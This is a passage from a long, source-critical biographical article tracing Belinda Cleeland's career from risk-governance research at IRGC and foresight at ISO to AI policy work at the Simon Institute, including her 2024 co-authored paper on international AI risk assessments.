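# Belinda Cleeland's career from risk governance to AI governance

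## Who is Belinda Cleeland, and how has her career run?

Belinda Cleeland is an Australian policy researcher who has worked in Geneva since about 2009, first on risk governance, later on international standards and most recently on artificial intelligence. She became Director of Policy at the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank that works on how countries can govern AI together. According to *Belinda Cleeland*, a short biography on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), she leads the institute's content team, which draws on research to write policy recommendations for the UN and other organisations through which states act jointly. This work matters because states have only recently begun to build international bodies to assess the risks of advanced AI. Her earlier jobs dealt with the related problems of how institutions can notice risks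 early and how experts from many countries can agree on a common standard.

Her first known employer in Geneva was the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a Swiss foundation that worked on risk governance, meaning the institutions, rules and processes societies use to identify, assess, manage and communicate about risks. She later headed research and innovation at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), through which national standards organisations agree international standards. ISO has 170 national members and almost 25,000 standards, all voluntary, according to the Geneva Internet Platform. The Simon Institute is much younger. Its founders, Stauffer and Seifert, announced it in March 2021 in *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)*. Digital Watch's directory entry, *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, gives its current focus as the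 diplomacy of frontier AI, the most capable current systems.

### Education and the main source for her career

Cleeland has a Bachelor of Arts with Honours in political science and French and a Bachelor of Science in biochemistry and genetics, both from the University of Melbourne. She also has a Master's degree in International Affairs from the Graduate Institute, Geneva. Her science degree was probably of some use at IRGC, whose reports around 2009 and 2010 covered synthetic biology, nanotechnology in food and the decline of pollinating insects.

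These details, along with her job titles at ISO and the Simon Institute, come from a three-paragraph biography that CSER publishes because she sits on its advisory board. Organisations commonly ask board members to supply their own biographies, so it is probably close to her own summary of her career. That makes it a good source for her degrees and titles, which she is unlikely to have got wrong, but a weaker one for anything a summary can leave out, such as junior posts, gaps and dates. Other documents confirm her time at IRGC in some detail. There is less outside evidence for her ISO post, and the biography is the only source for her degrees.

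### The dates of her posts

The biography gives no start or end dates for the three posts, and its only figure is 15 years of experience in Geneva's international sector. The text is undated, but a copy captured in November 2024 already included that figure, so the 15 years began around the end of 2009 at the latest, or somewhat earlier if the text was already old by then.

This agrees with IRGC's publications, where her name appears from 2009 to 2011. Her last dated work there is from November 2011. IRGC's account of a conference that opened on 3 November lists her and Michel Maila, a member of its board, as the presenters of the introductory talk at a roundtable on emerging risks (IRGC, 2011). IRGC uses "emerging risk" to mean a new risk, or a familiar one that appears in new or unfamiliar conditions. A note to Cleeland's article in *Contributing Factors to the Emergence of Systemic Risks*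 describes her as a project manager at IRGC, and the article's reference list includes a document downloaded on 22 November 2011, so she was still on the staff in the last weeks of that year.

Cleeland had probably left IRGC by the end of 2012. IRGC's *Annual Report 2013* (2014) names the five members of the secretariat in December 2013, the outside helpers and interns who supported them that year, and one person who left in 2013, a project manager called Naima Amarouche. Cleeland is not in any of these groups. The staff was small and the report lists it in detail, so if she had left during 2013, she should have been named with Amarouche. She is also missing from the list of permanent staff at 31 December 2014 in IRGC's *Annual Report 2014* (2014). A staff list for 2012 might show the month she left, but the *Annual Reports* that IRGC keeps online begin with 2013.

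The only dated evidence of Cleeland's time at ISO is indirect. Catalani Gabriel (2022) thanks "Ms Belinda Cleeland", along with his supervisor and co-supervisor, in *Supporting National Standards Bodies to Stimulate Education About Standardization*, a master's thesis submitted to the University of Geneva in April 2022. The thesis is about how to help national standards bodies, which are ISO's members, so the acknowledgement is consistent with her working on research at ISO at the time, though a byline or staff list would be stronger evidence. The biography names no employer between IRGC and ISO, which suggests that she spent much of the decade after 2012 at ISO, but it is only three paragraphs long and could easily have left out another job.

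Cleeland joined the Simon Institute no earlier than 2021, when it was founded, and was working there by November 2024. If the thesis reflects her work at ISO, she changed employers between April 2022 and November 2024.

| Post | In post by | Still in post in | Limits on the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRGC, project manager | 2009, on the evidence of IRGC's publications | Late November 2011, from Cleeland's article | Start date unknown; probably left by the end of 2012, since IRGC does not list her for 2013 |
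| ISO, Head of Research and Innovation | April 2022, indirectly, from Catalani Gabriel | April 2022, from the same thesis | Start and end dates unknown; left by November 2024 |
| Simon Institute, Director of Policy | November 2024, from CSER | November 2024, from the same biography | Start date unknown; not before 2021 |

### How IRGC came to be at EPFL

Because of the foundation's history, anyone who looks up IRGC today will soon find EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and may conclude that Cleeland worked there.

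IRGC grew out of informal talks at the Engelberg Forum in Switzerland at the start of the century. Leading figures from companies, government and universities concluded there that ordinary management could not handle many risks, which needed the broader approach they called governance. *The International Risk Governance Council* (Morgan, Florin and colleagues, 2025) is an insider account of this history. Granger Morgan chaired IRGC's Scientific and Technical Council, which drew up its programme of work, and Marie-Valentine Florin ran its secretariat, so their view of how much IRGC achieved deserves some caution. Annual reports from the time confirm the important dates.

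Charles Kleiber, then head of the Swiss government's secretariat for education and research, was a driving force behind the decision to make IRGC an independent, non-profit foundation. It began work in Geneva in 2003. Much of its funding came from the secretariat, the Swiss development agency and companies such as the reinsurer Swiss Re and the French electricity company EDF. In 2005 IRGC published its Risk Governance Framework, a general method for assessing, managing and communicating about risk. Ortwin Renn of the University of Stuttgart had led its development. Much of IRGC's later work built on the framework. Some reports applied its ideas to a single field, such as bioenergy or carbon capture. Others dealt with general questions, including the origins of emerging risks, which Cleeland worked on.

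After almost a decade, the Swiss secretariat reviewed IRGC's contribution and proposed that one of the country's federal institutes of technology host and support the foundation, so that Swiss research and teaching would benefit more from it. The options were the institutes in Zurich and Lausanne. Philippe Gillet, then a vice-president of EPFL, the Lausanne institute, indicated that it would create an International Risk Governance Center, and in June 2012 IRGC moved its offices from Geneva to the Lausanne campus.

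After the offices moved, EPFL replaced the Swiss secretariat as IRGC's main funder on 1 January 2013, with a commitment that ran to 2016. By the end of 2013, Gillet was chairman of the foundation's board. IRGC still described itself as an independent foundation in that year's report. It also reported that it had helped set up a risk centre at EPFL, though under yet another name, the EPFL Center on Risk Analysis and Governance.

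The International Risk Governance Center at EPFL appears as a separate organisation only later. IRGC's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) says that since 2016 the initials had covered two "distinct and independent entities": the Center, part of EPFL, and the older Council, which remained a foundation with its seat on the same campus. They held a joint strategy meeting in January 2018 and issued a joint annual report. According to IRGC's website, the Center organised all IRGC activities from 2016 to 2022.

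In its last years, IRGC struggled to find other sources of funding. Morgan and colleagues attribute this to its being an academic institution that acted as a think tank, and to its international outlook aimed at a broad audience. IRGC explored mergers with several Swiss bodies, then closed in 2023. Its assets went to a laboratory for energy systems analysis at the Paul Scherrer Institute, another Swiss federal research institute. EPFL archived IRGC's website and publications.

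### Whether she worked at EPFL

No document shows Cleeland on EPFL's staff. The byline of her 2011 article reads "International Risk Governance Council, Geneva", and the contact details list an office in Châtelaine, some sixty kilometres from EPFL. The Council moved seven months later. CSER also names the Council and does not mention EPFL or the Center. The Center took its 2016 form about four years after she had probably left.

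The mistake is still easy to make. The Council and the Center shared initials, a campus, a newsletter and, for years, a managing director, so a reader who sees "IRGC" in a list of publications has to check the year to tell which is meant. Cleeland contributed as a staff member to IRGC's 2010 report on the origins of emerging risks, which came out while the foundation was still in Geneva. But the list of publications in Morgan and colleagues' 2025 history links to a copy of the report in Infoscience, EPFL's online repository, where its record looks much like that of a work by EPFL's own researchers. A record there is poor evidence of where an author worked, because Infoscience also holds the 2025 history, whose first author is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

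Her last recorded talk for IRGC was at a November 2011 conference that EPFL co-organised and hosted in the Rolex Learning Center on its Lausanne campus. IRGC also had speakers there from Japan, India and the United States, so a place on the programme does not show who employed a speaker.

It is unclear where Cleeland worked in the second half of 2012. If she was still with IRGC in June of that year, she may have moved to Lausanne with the secretariat and spent up to about six months in an office at EPFL. She would have been an employee of the foundation, whose main funder was still the Swiss government.

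## What did Cleeland work on at the International Risk Governance Council?

Cleeland was a principal author of a 2009 IRGC report on why institutions handle known risks badly. In 2010 she helped to prepare a concept note and a longer report for IRGC on a related problem, how new risks arise. She wrote her own IRGC article on that problem in December 2011.

### Why risk governance fails

IRGC noticed the same faults in several of the fields it had studied, and it catalogued them in *Risk Governance Deficits* (2009). A deficit is either a deficiency, where part of the process is missing, or a failure, where people do not act or their action does not work.

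The principal authors were John D. Graham, a dean at Indiana University, Beat Habegger, a researcher at ETH Zurich, and two IRGC staff members, Cleeland and Marie-Valentine Florin. Graham also sat on a steering committee with Ortwin Renn, Joyce Tait and Timothy Walker, all of whom contributed text. It is therefore impossible to tell which parts of the main report Cleeland wrote, but she signed one of the case studies.

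The catalogue has 23 deficits, ten in assessing risks and thirteen in managing them. Assessment means gathering and interpreting knowledge, including knowledge of what people value and fear. Management means taking responsibility and acting. Two fisheries in the report illustrate the difference. Managers of a cod fishery relied on a faulty model that overestimated the population by as much as 100%, set quotas too high and had to close the fishery in 1992, which better science might have prevented. In the 1960s, managers of North Sea herring knew that stocks were dangerously low and still failed to respond.

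Deficits can also lead to too much action. The US Food and Drug Administration tried to ban the sweetener saccharin after huge doses caused bladder tumours in rodents, and later research showed those tests had little relevance to people.

### BSE in the United Kingdom

Cleeland's case study was about BSE, or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease that cattle caught from feed containing the remains of infected animals. The 2009 report includes a summary. IRGC issued the full version, *The Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE) Epidemic in the United Kingdom*, to accompany the report, though it is undated.

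British government vets first identified BSE in November 1986. Nobody knew whether it could infect people, so officials reasoned by analogy with scrapie, a similar disease of sheep that does not spread to other species. This was a deficit of factual knowledge, which was hard to avoid with a new disease. In February 1989 an expert group under Sir Richard Southwood concluded that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but warned that the consequences would be very serious if this was wrong. Ministers and officials repeated the conclusion for years and paid little attention to the warning. Cleeland classes this as misrepresenting information, a deficit of assessment.

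The management was also poor. In 1988 the government banned the use of cattle and sheep remains in feed for these animals, which almost immediately cut the infection rate by about 80%. But it gave the feed trade five weeks to use up its stocks, and thousands more cattle caught the disease. In November 1989 it banned certain cattle offal from human food. It chose tissues of low commercial value and exempted some that were worth more or were hard to remove. When inspectors made unannounced visits to abattoirs in 1995, they found 48% were breaking the rules.

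Cleeland traces much of this to the Ministry of Agriculture, which had to protect both the beef industry and food safety. It did not consult the Department of Health about the human risks until March 1988. She also shows how one deficit can cause another. The local authorities that enforced the offal rules saw little reason to be strict, because the government had told them beef was safe.

In March 1996 the British government's advisers announced that they had found a new human disease, now known as variant CJD, and that BSE was the likely cause. By September 2009 variant CJD had killed 165 people in Britain. Farmers and officials had slaughtered 4.4 million cattle as a precaution.

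Many of the policy-makers responsible later said they had been extremely cautious. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone disagree in *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*, arguing that government policy was not truly precautionary and did not take proper account of the scientific evidence. Cleeland cites their work repeatedly and agrees with them. She also relies heavily on the official BSE inquiry, so her study applies IRGC's categories to facts others had established and adds little new evidence about the epidemic.

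BSE is also an easy case for these categories, because few people now defend the government's response. Genetically modified crops are a harder case. Tait, who wrote IRGC's case study on them, considers the European Union's strict rules inefficient and too responsive to political pressure, but acknowledges that others see them as a victory for environmental and consumer groups over large companies. Whether the rules show a deficit depends on how much weight people give to innovation, precaution and public opinion. An organisation can use IRGC's list to look for its own weak points, but not to settle this kind of dispute.

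Terje Aven, a specialist in risk analysis at Stavanger University in Norway, criticized the report in *On risk governance deficits*, a 2011 paper in *Safety Science*. He had taken part in IRGC's expert meetings on emerging risks in 2009. Cleeland's article from the end of 2011 does not cite his paper.

IRGC itself followed the report with a policy brief, also called *Risk Governance Deficits* (2010), which contains a summary and added recommendations.

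### How new risks arise

IRGC's next project examined the origins of emerging risks. It aimed to find out what past risks had in common in their early stages, without trying to predict the next one. IRGC's *Emerging risks* (2010) is the project's concept note. Graham prepared it with three members of the secretariat: Florin, Cleeland and Chris Bunting, who was IRGC's secretary general. They drew on a roundtable of 30 experts in June 2009 and a workshop that December, but presented the note as their own view, not a consensus.

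The note divides the origins of a risk into sources, drivers and governance issues. With malaria, for example, the parasite is the source, and a warming climate can be a driver if it allows the disease to thrive in new places. How well health agencies monitor and respond to the disease is a governance issue, which can also make the harm larger or smaller.

Later in 2010 IRGC published its main report on the subject, *The Emergence of Risks*, which replaced the three-part scheme with a single list of twelve "contributing factors". The report defines these as generic conditions that can make a new risk more likely or its consequences more severe. It compares them to the nutrients in soil, which affect whether a seed grows and how well.

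The full text of IRGC's *The Emergence of Risks* also contains a more exact account of causation, philosopher J. L. Mackie's INUS model. In this model, different combinations of factors can produce the same outcome. A risk might arise from A, B and E together, or from A, B, C and D together. E cannot cause the risk alone, but it is a necessary part of the first combination. Removing E therefore stops the first combination from producing the risk, but not the second.

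Cleeland had a smaller part in this report than in the one on deficits. The principal authors were Graham and nine participants in the December 2009 workshop, including the physicist Dirk Helbing, the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon and Erik Millstone, whose work on BSE Cleeland had used. According to a note in her 2011 article, she supported them, along with Florin and Martin Weymann of the reinsurer Swiss Re.

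The table lists all twelve factors with examples from the report. The last column gives the level at which Cleeland later placed each one.

| Factor | How it can contribute to a risk | Example | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific unknowns | People overlook a risk or misjudge its size | The early years of HIV/AIDS | Structure |
| 2. Loss of safety margins | Fast, closely connected systems have little slack to absorb a shock | Megacities | Structure |
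| 3. Positive feedback | A system amplifies a disturbance | Melting Arctic ice | Structure |
| 4. Varying susceptibilities to risk | The same hazard harms some groups more than others | Earthquakes | Structure |
| 5. Conflicts about interests, values and science | Disputes obstruct assessment and early action | Genetically modified crops in India | Society |
| 6. Social dynamics | Social change creates harm, though it can also reduce it | Obesity | Society |
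| 7. Technological advances | A technology spreads without enough research, monitoring or regulation | Geo-engineering | Society |
| 8. Temporal complications | Harm appears slowly, or later than decision-makers plan for | The public finances of ageing societies | Individual actors |
| 9. Communication | Information is late, incomplete, misleading or absent | Toyota's loss of public trust | Individual actors |
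| 10. Information asymmetries | Some people know important things about a risk that others do not | The financial crisis of 2007–08 | Individual actors |
| 11. Perverse incentives | Rewards encourage recklessness or discourage prevention | Melamine in Chinese milk | Individual actors |
| 12. Malicious motives and acts | People do harm on purpose, and connected infrastructure extends its reach | Threats to IT systems | Individual actors |

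IRGC describes the list as the collective judgement of its experts, who drew on published research and their own experience. This is a reasonable start, but nearly all the examples are cases in which something went wrong. They do not show how often the same factors were present without a serious risk emerging, which a manager would need to know before treating a factor as a warning sign.

### Cleeland's article on systemic risk

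Cleeland's article, *Contributing Factors to the Emergence of Systemic Risks*, appeared in a German technology assessment journal, in an issue on systemic risk. A systemic risk spreads through connected systems and typically crosses countries and economic sectors. She is the only named author, but according to the article's notes, she "compiled" the text, which is based on the 2010 report. Most of the ideas are therefore IRGC's. The three levels may be her own addition, since they do not appear in the report's executive summary.

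Cleeland begins with the "systems perspective", which means studying how the parts of a system affect each other and how the whole affects the parts. Reductionism, by contrast, explains a system by breaking it into its parts. It can work for simple risks, but she argues that it usually cannot fully explain systemic ones. Toyota, for instance, had tested the parts of its cars thoroughly, but after a safety scandal its head of quality admitted that the company had not looked carefully enough at how the parts performed together under different conditions.

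Pollination is a larger example, because climate change, invasive species and chemical pollution all affect pollinating insects. Together they might reduce pollination enough to harm wild plants, food production and even industries such as perfume. A specialist who studied only one of these pressures could easily miss the danger.

The article also distinguishes complex systems from complicated ones. A complicated system may have many parts, but they interact in predictable ways. The parts of a complex system adapt to each other, and the whole can behave in ways that nobody could predict from them, as a flock of birds does. Small causes can have large effects, sometimes after a long delay. The system may also cross a threshold and change abruptly, as when a fishery collapses. It may not return to its old state once the cause has gone. Unemployment, for example, often stays high long after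 a recession ends.

These traits make prediction difficult, but not always hopeless. Some systems fluctuate more widely or recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold, and an observer may be able to detect this. Complex systems can also reorganise themselves to withstand shocks, which makes some risks less likely. Cleeland advises risk managers to find out whether their system is complex in this sense, and then which of the traits it has, before they choose what to do.

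She then suggests one way to group the twelve factors into three levels. Factors 1–4 concern the structure of systems and the conditions that interact with it, such as geography and genetics. Factors 5–7 operate in society as a whole, through culture, politics and technology. Factors 8–12 come from the decisions of particular people and institutions. She concedes that the boundaries are loose and that communication could influence many of the other factors. Scientific unknowns also fit the first level rather awkwardly, because they depend on what researchers know at least as much as on the system itself.

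The rest of the article examines factors 2, 3 and 4, which she considers especially relevant to systemic risk.

### Loss of safety margins

A system's safety margin is the difference between the stress on it and the stress it can cope with. Close connections between its parts tend to reduce this margin, because trouble in one part reaches the others almost immediately. Two separate failures may combine unexpectedly, or a single failure may set off a cascade, as when one bank's collapse brings down others.

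The numbers in this example are invented. Four power lines supply a city, and each can carry 100 units of electricity. The city uses 280 units, so each line carries 70. If a storm brings down one line, the other three must carry about 93 units each (280 ÷ 3), which is within their limit, so the city still has power.

Demand then grows until each line carries 80 units, or 320 in total. Every line still has a fifth of its capacity to spare, so an engineer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong. But if one line fails, the other three must carry 320 ÷ 3, or about 107 units each. This exceeds their capacity, so they fail too and the whole city loses power. Losing one line causes a blackout only if the load is above the critical level of 75 units per line.

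Cleeland's remedies are firewalls, redundancy and resilience. A firewall limits how far damage can spread. In the example, it could be a switch that cuts off customers who together use 35 units as soon as a line fails. The other lines would then carry 95 units each, and most of the city would keep its power. Redundancy means spare capacity, such as a fifth line. Each line would then normally carry 64 units, and 80 after a failure. She says resilience requires each part to be able to get help from the others but also to manage alone in an emergency. A hospital with its own generator would be an example.

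These measures are hard to fund because they may be expensive and bring no benefit until something goes wrong. With a fifth line, the city would pay for 500 units of capacity to deliver 320, and in most years the extra line would look like a waste. Shareholders and taxpayers press organisations to cut such spending, which Cleeland warns can leave safety margins dangerously low. She says special incentives are often necessary, but does not say what they should be or who should pay for them. She also points out that action against one risk can use up the safety margin against another.

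### Positive feedback and varying susceptibility

In positive feedback, a system responds to a disturbance by making it larger. "Positive" refers only to the direction of the change, and the result is often bad. In a financial panic, nervous investors sell, prices fall, and the fall frightens others into selling. A warming atmosphere melts permafrost, which releases methane and causes more warming. Negative feedback counteracts a disturbance, as when the body regulates its temperature.

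Close connections create more opportunities for feedback, but feedback can also be powerful in fairly simple systems. Cleeland therefore tells risk managers to look for feedback itself, not only for connections. Sudden changes in behaviour, or effects out of proportion to their causes, may be signs of feedback. Healthy systems need both positive and negative feedback, so it is useful to ask which kind dominates.

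Varying susceptibility means that the same event affects people differently. A rise in sea level threatens some coasts more than others, depending on their slope, buildings and storms. Some people gain from a change that harms others, as shipping companies may from melting Arctic ice. Poorer households and countries are often more exposed to a risk and less able to respond. People also misjudge their own susceptibility. Smokers, for example, may think they are safer than other smokers because they feel in control of the habit.

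Unlike feedback and safety margins, which are mechanisms inside a system, this factor affects who suffers and how badly. Cleeland includes it because a systemic risk reaches many different groups. An average estimate of harm can therefore mislead, especially as susceptibility changes over time.

### From explanation to guidance

Cleeland writes that her list of twelve factors may not be exhaustive and cannot replace detailed knowledge of a particular risk. She also accepts that it does not immediately suggest many concrete solutions. A manager could use it as a set of prompts, but would still have to decide which factors matter and how much. The article offers no method for weighing them against each other.

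Her answer to the lack of solutions is partly that institutions need better surveillance and data, regular reviews of how they make decisions, and enough flexibility to change course. She argues they also need a "risk culture" in which people can be open about what they do not know. IRGC had already begun to work on the obstacles to this, and its 2011 concept note grouped them under eleven themes.

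Michel Maila, her fellow speaker at the November 2011 roundtable on emerging risks, was a vice president for risk management at the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group. He had been a principal author of the 2010 report. According to IRGC's *emerging risk* web page, the project's second phase led to the *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* in 2015, after Cleeland had left.

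## What did Cleeland do at ISO and the Simon Institute, and where is she now?

As Head of Research and Innovation at ISO, Cleeland led its research on the effects of international standards and its foresight work, which looked for future subjects for standards. Her CSER biography lists both tasks. She then moved to the Simon Institute, where she became Director of Policy. Both posts sound more senior than her job as a project manager at IRGC, but fewer publications from them carry her name, so most of the evidence is about the collective work of her ISO unit and of the institute's staff.

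### Foresight at ISO

Foresight is the systematic study of trends and possible futures to inform present decisions. It is useful to ISO because a standard usually takes about three years to develop, and a technology can spread widely in that time. If ISO starts late, companies and countries may already have settled on incompatible methods.

ISO therefore developed a Standardization Foresight Framework. Its first phase was "environmental scanning", a search for outside trends that might affect the organisation, which produced the *ISO Trend Report 2022*. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the US member of ISO, asked for comments on the report earlier in 2022 and reported its release on 22 September in *ISO Releases Foresight Trend Report 2022* (2022).

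The Research and Innovation Unit, part of ISO's permanent staff in Geneva, did the scanning. ISO's web page for the report, *The future has begun*, describes the method, which ISO developed with foresight experts from Future Impacts. The unit started from trend reports that governments, think tanks, research institutes, consulting firms and other organisations had already published. Each report had to be less than five years old, include references, explain how its trends were identified and cover at least a whole region of the world. It also had to come from a reputable source with no ideological bias or profit motive, though ISO does not explain how consulting firms met this condition.

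The unit picked the trends from these reports that came up most often or had a strong link to standards. It judged that link by comparing each trend with the work that ISO's technical committees were doing or planning. It then sorted the trends under society, technology, environment, economy, politics and science, with 15 subcategories. It generally left out single events such as the COVID-19 pandemic and the war in Ukraine, because it wanted long-term forces that were already having visible effects around the world.

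This method is fairly quick and easy to check, but it favours what people already know. Trend reports often draw on each other, so ten reports that mention the same trend may represent far fewer than ten independent opinions. The comparison with ISO's own programme also favours subjects on which ISO is already active. In a passage that ANSI quotes, ISO accepted that many of the trends would be familiar and hoped that readers would gain a broader view from seeing them together. The report was probably more useful for planning than for spotting an emerging risk in IRGC's sense, since a new danger might appear in only one or two of the sources.

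### From a trend to a standard

Each trend has an entry on ISO's website that describes it and lists any ISO committees and main standards that already deal with it. A short or empty list may point to a gap that a new standard could fill.

ISO explored one subject further in a later foresight brief, *Sustainable Production 2030+*. The brief covers current and expected changes in how companies make things, followed by a chapter on how ISO could meet future needs for standards in this field.

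As a hypothetical example of the last step, suppose manufacturers start to buy much more recycled plastic from one another. Buyers need to know how pure each batch is, but laboratories may test purity differently and get different results. A new standard could define a common test and a set of grades. ISO's existing plastics committee could take on the work, though it might need help from waste specialists. If the committee found an existing test good enough, the trend would not lead to a new standard, even though it mattered to industry.

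The unit also charted the links between trends. ISO expected many future challenges to arise where once separate fields meet, such as biology and information technology. Cleeland's 2011 article similarly argued that a specialist who studies one pressure on pollinating insects can miss the danger of the pressures combined. But the idea is common in foresight work, so the resemblance is poor evidence that she wrote this part of the report.

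Cleeland may well have headed the unit while it prepared the *Trend Report*, since she was probably at ISO in April 2022, a few months before the release. However, ISO's description of the method names no individuals, so her share of the work is unknown.

### Research on the effects of standards

Her second task at ISO was to lead research into what international standards achieve. ISO's work on this question includes *International Standards and Trade* (2020), which reviews selected studies of how standards affect trade and lists questions for further research. The Research and Innovation Unit also created a network for people who study standardisation, and ISO offered a research grant.

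In February 2021 ISO opened an online Research Library of studies by its members, academics and international organisations. ISO's *Studies show standards contribute to economic growth* (2021) announced the library and cited research published by ISO's members, which attributed 28% of GDP growth in the Nordic countries and the UK to standards. It also cited a French survey in which more than 66% of companies said that standards increased their profits, and 69% thought standardisation had a positive effect on their business.

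These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Studies of economic growth usually compare the number of standards in force with output or productivity over several decades. Both tend to rise over time, and a growing economy also creates demand for new standards, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth the standards caused. The French survey measured what companies believed, and those that had paid to comply with a standard may be inclined to think the money was well spent.

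ISO also had an interest in the answer. Its secretary-general, Sergio Mujica, said that building the evidence was "vital for demonstrating the value of our work". Cleeland's biography describes her task in terms closer to finding out what the effects are, good or bad, which is a different aim. It is unclear whether she was already at ISO when the review and the library appeared.

### The Simon Institute before and after 2023

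Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer met while studying international relations in 2014. The next year they founded a Geneva group within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. In 2021 they set up the Simon Institute to help the UN and other multilateral bodies deal with global catastrophic risks, such as an engineered pandemic. One of its first projects was a pandemic exercise for people who work on the treaty that bans biological weapons.

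The founders chose to work mostly inside policy networks, with little public campaigning. They argued that people who start a campaign can easily lose control of it, and that politicians under pressure may do whatever looks best at the time. A reader of their plans objected that public movements, such as those on climate change and civil rights, seem to have created openings for new policy. The founders replied that such pressure is useful once somebody has a detailed proposal ready to push through. This is a reasonable position for a new organisation with few staff, but it also means that outsiders see little of what the institute does. Digital Watch reports that the institute still supports individual policy-makers privately.

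The institute's early publications were about risk in general. It wrote a study of existential risk and rapid technological change for a review of the Sendai Framework, the UN's agreement on reducing disaster risk. Existential risks are those that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The institute also worked with the UN's disaster risk office on a report about hazards that can escalate. That subject is close to the systemic risks Cleeland had written about at IRGC, but there is no evidence that she worked on either document.

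In 2023 the Simon Institute narrowed its focus to AI governance because it considered AI one of the most consequential technologies of the time. Its paper *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models* appears to date from about then, since it mentions three workshops on "future-proofing the UN" in the previous six months, and the institute held one on a very similar theme in January 2023. The paper was a submission to the UN's Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that states adopted in September 2024. After studying other submissions and consulting interested groups, the institute chose to concentrate on foundation models, large AI systems that people can adapt to many tasks. It warned that nobody could reliably align these models with human values and called for more research into how they work internally.

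Cleeland could have joined before or after this change, because 2023 falls in the middle of the period when she probably left ISO. Her biography describes the institute by its original purpose, reducing global catastrophic risks, which might suggest that she joined before the change, though the institute could have kept using an old description. She had probably joined by August 2024, when the Carnegie Endowment (2024) published a paper she co-wrote on international scientific assessments of AI's risks.

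### Director of Policy

According to CSER, Cleeland's content team aims for the safe development of "transformative technologies", those that could change society profoundly. The team has to combine the findings of many studies, explain them in terms diplomats can use, and make recommendations that states are able to carry out. If researchers find that tests of AI systems often miss dangerous abilities, for example, a diplomat still needs to know which UN body could act on this and what wording to propose. The team therefore has to understand UN procedure as well as AI.

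The institute's response to the first full draft of the Global Digital Compact, in April 2024, is a good example of this kind of work. It ran to seven pages, according to SebastianSchmidt (2024), in *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*, an admiring summary on an online forum. The institute praised the draft for making precise commitments, including four new bodies or mechanisms, and for using existing institutions where possible. It also found four gaps:

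- The draft treated AI as a single technology. The institute wanted states to distinguish narrow systems from advanced ones, so that they could guard against the dangers of AI and still share its benefits widely.
- It had no "red lines", thresholds beyond which the risk would be unacceptable.
- It overlooked how much the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, contributes to the AI supply chain.
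- It did not settle where and how states would make decisions about AI together.

The last gap is perhaps the most important, because states that agree on a red line still need a way to decide whether a company or country has crossed it. Red lines are also hard to write. A threshold based on computing power is easy to measure but may soon be out of date, and one based on dangerous abilities depends on tests that may be unreliable.

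It is hard to say how much the institute influenced the Compact, because hundreds of contributors, including China and Microsoft, sent submissions, and several may have asked for the same changes. Cleeland's part in the institute's response is also unknown. The work falls within her team's remit, but she may not yet have started the job, and the summary credits the institute as a whole.

### Courses and briefings for diplomats

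The institute also teaches. Digital Watch lists a three-part series of briefings on AI governance for diplomatic missions in Geneva, courses in English and French for missions in New York, and live demonstrations of what AI systems can do. Other briefings covered compute governance (using control over advanced chips and data centres to influence who can build powerful AI) and benefit-sharing (spreading the gains from AI among countries). This teaching is probably most valuable to small missions, where one diplomat may have to follow AI along with several unrelated subjects.

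Some of these events were close to Cleeland's earlier work. The January 2023 workshop dealt partly with how technical standards could align countries' approaches to technology. In September 2023 the institute and the UN Futures Lab Network held a foresight workshop on how frontier technologies might develop. Cleeland had led foresight at ISO, so she would have been an obvious person to organise either event, but Digital Watch does not name the organisers.

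Luma's *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, the page for an event in San Francisco, lists the institute's main priority until September 2025 as the UN Scientific Panel, a group of experts who assess evidence on AI for member states. The institute was also exploring projects on mediation between the United States and China. It argued that American diplomacy had become too weak to explain the country's actions, which caused misunderstandings among allies and rivals.

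On the page, the institute presents itself as a neutral facilitator but also says that the West needs to keep "authoritarian AI capabilities in check", partly through export controls. The institute may have chosen these words to appeal to an American audience, but a Chinese diplomat who read them could reasonably doubt the institute's neutrality, which it would need as a mediator. The page does not mention Cleeland, so it does not show what she thinks of export controls or China.

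### Her own statements and present position

Apart from the 2024 paper, it is hard to find signed articles, recorded talks or interviews by Cleeland from her time at the Simon Institute. Some may well exist, particularly as the institute does much of its work in closed meetings. Her personal views on subjects such as red lines or relations with China are unknown for now, and she may not agree with everything the institute publishes.

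It is also unclear when she joined the advisory board of CSER, which studies risks of human extinction and the collapse of civilisation, or what she has advised on.

A November 2024 copy of Cleeland's CSER biography lists her as Director of Policy at the Simon Institute. Digital Watch's 2025 profile of the institute does not list its staff. She may still have the job, but no later source confirms it.

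## What did Cleeland's 2024 co-authored paper propose on assessing AI's risks, and what followed?

In August 2024 Cleeland and 23 co-authors argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) that the world needs two regular scientific reports on AI. The UN would write a broad report with its member states, and independent scientists elsewhere would write a faster, annual one on the risks of advanced AI. By 2026 there were two reports, but independent scientists write both of them and governments do not approve either.

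### Who wrote the paper

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, published the paper with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. The lead authors were Hadrien Pouget of Carnegie and Claire Dennis of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Four of the 24 authors worked at the Simon Institute: Cleeland, already listed as Director of Policy in the author notes; the founders, Seifert and Stauffer; and Malou Estier, who studied UN processes. Others came from Cambridge, from the American research organisation RAND and from Concordia AI, an AI safety group in Beijing.

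The paper grew out of an expert workshop held in July 2024 under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Because it has so many authors, the paper carries a notice that authorship does not imply agreement with every point. It is therefore good evidence of a project Cleeland chose to join and of the people she worked with, but not of her opinion on any single recommendation.

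### Why one report would not be enough

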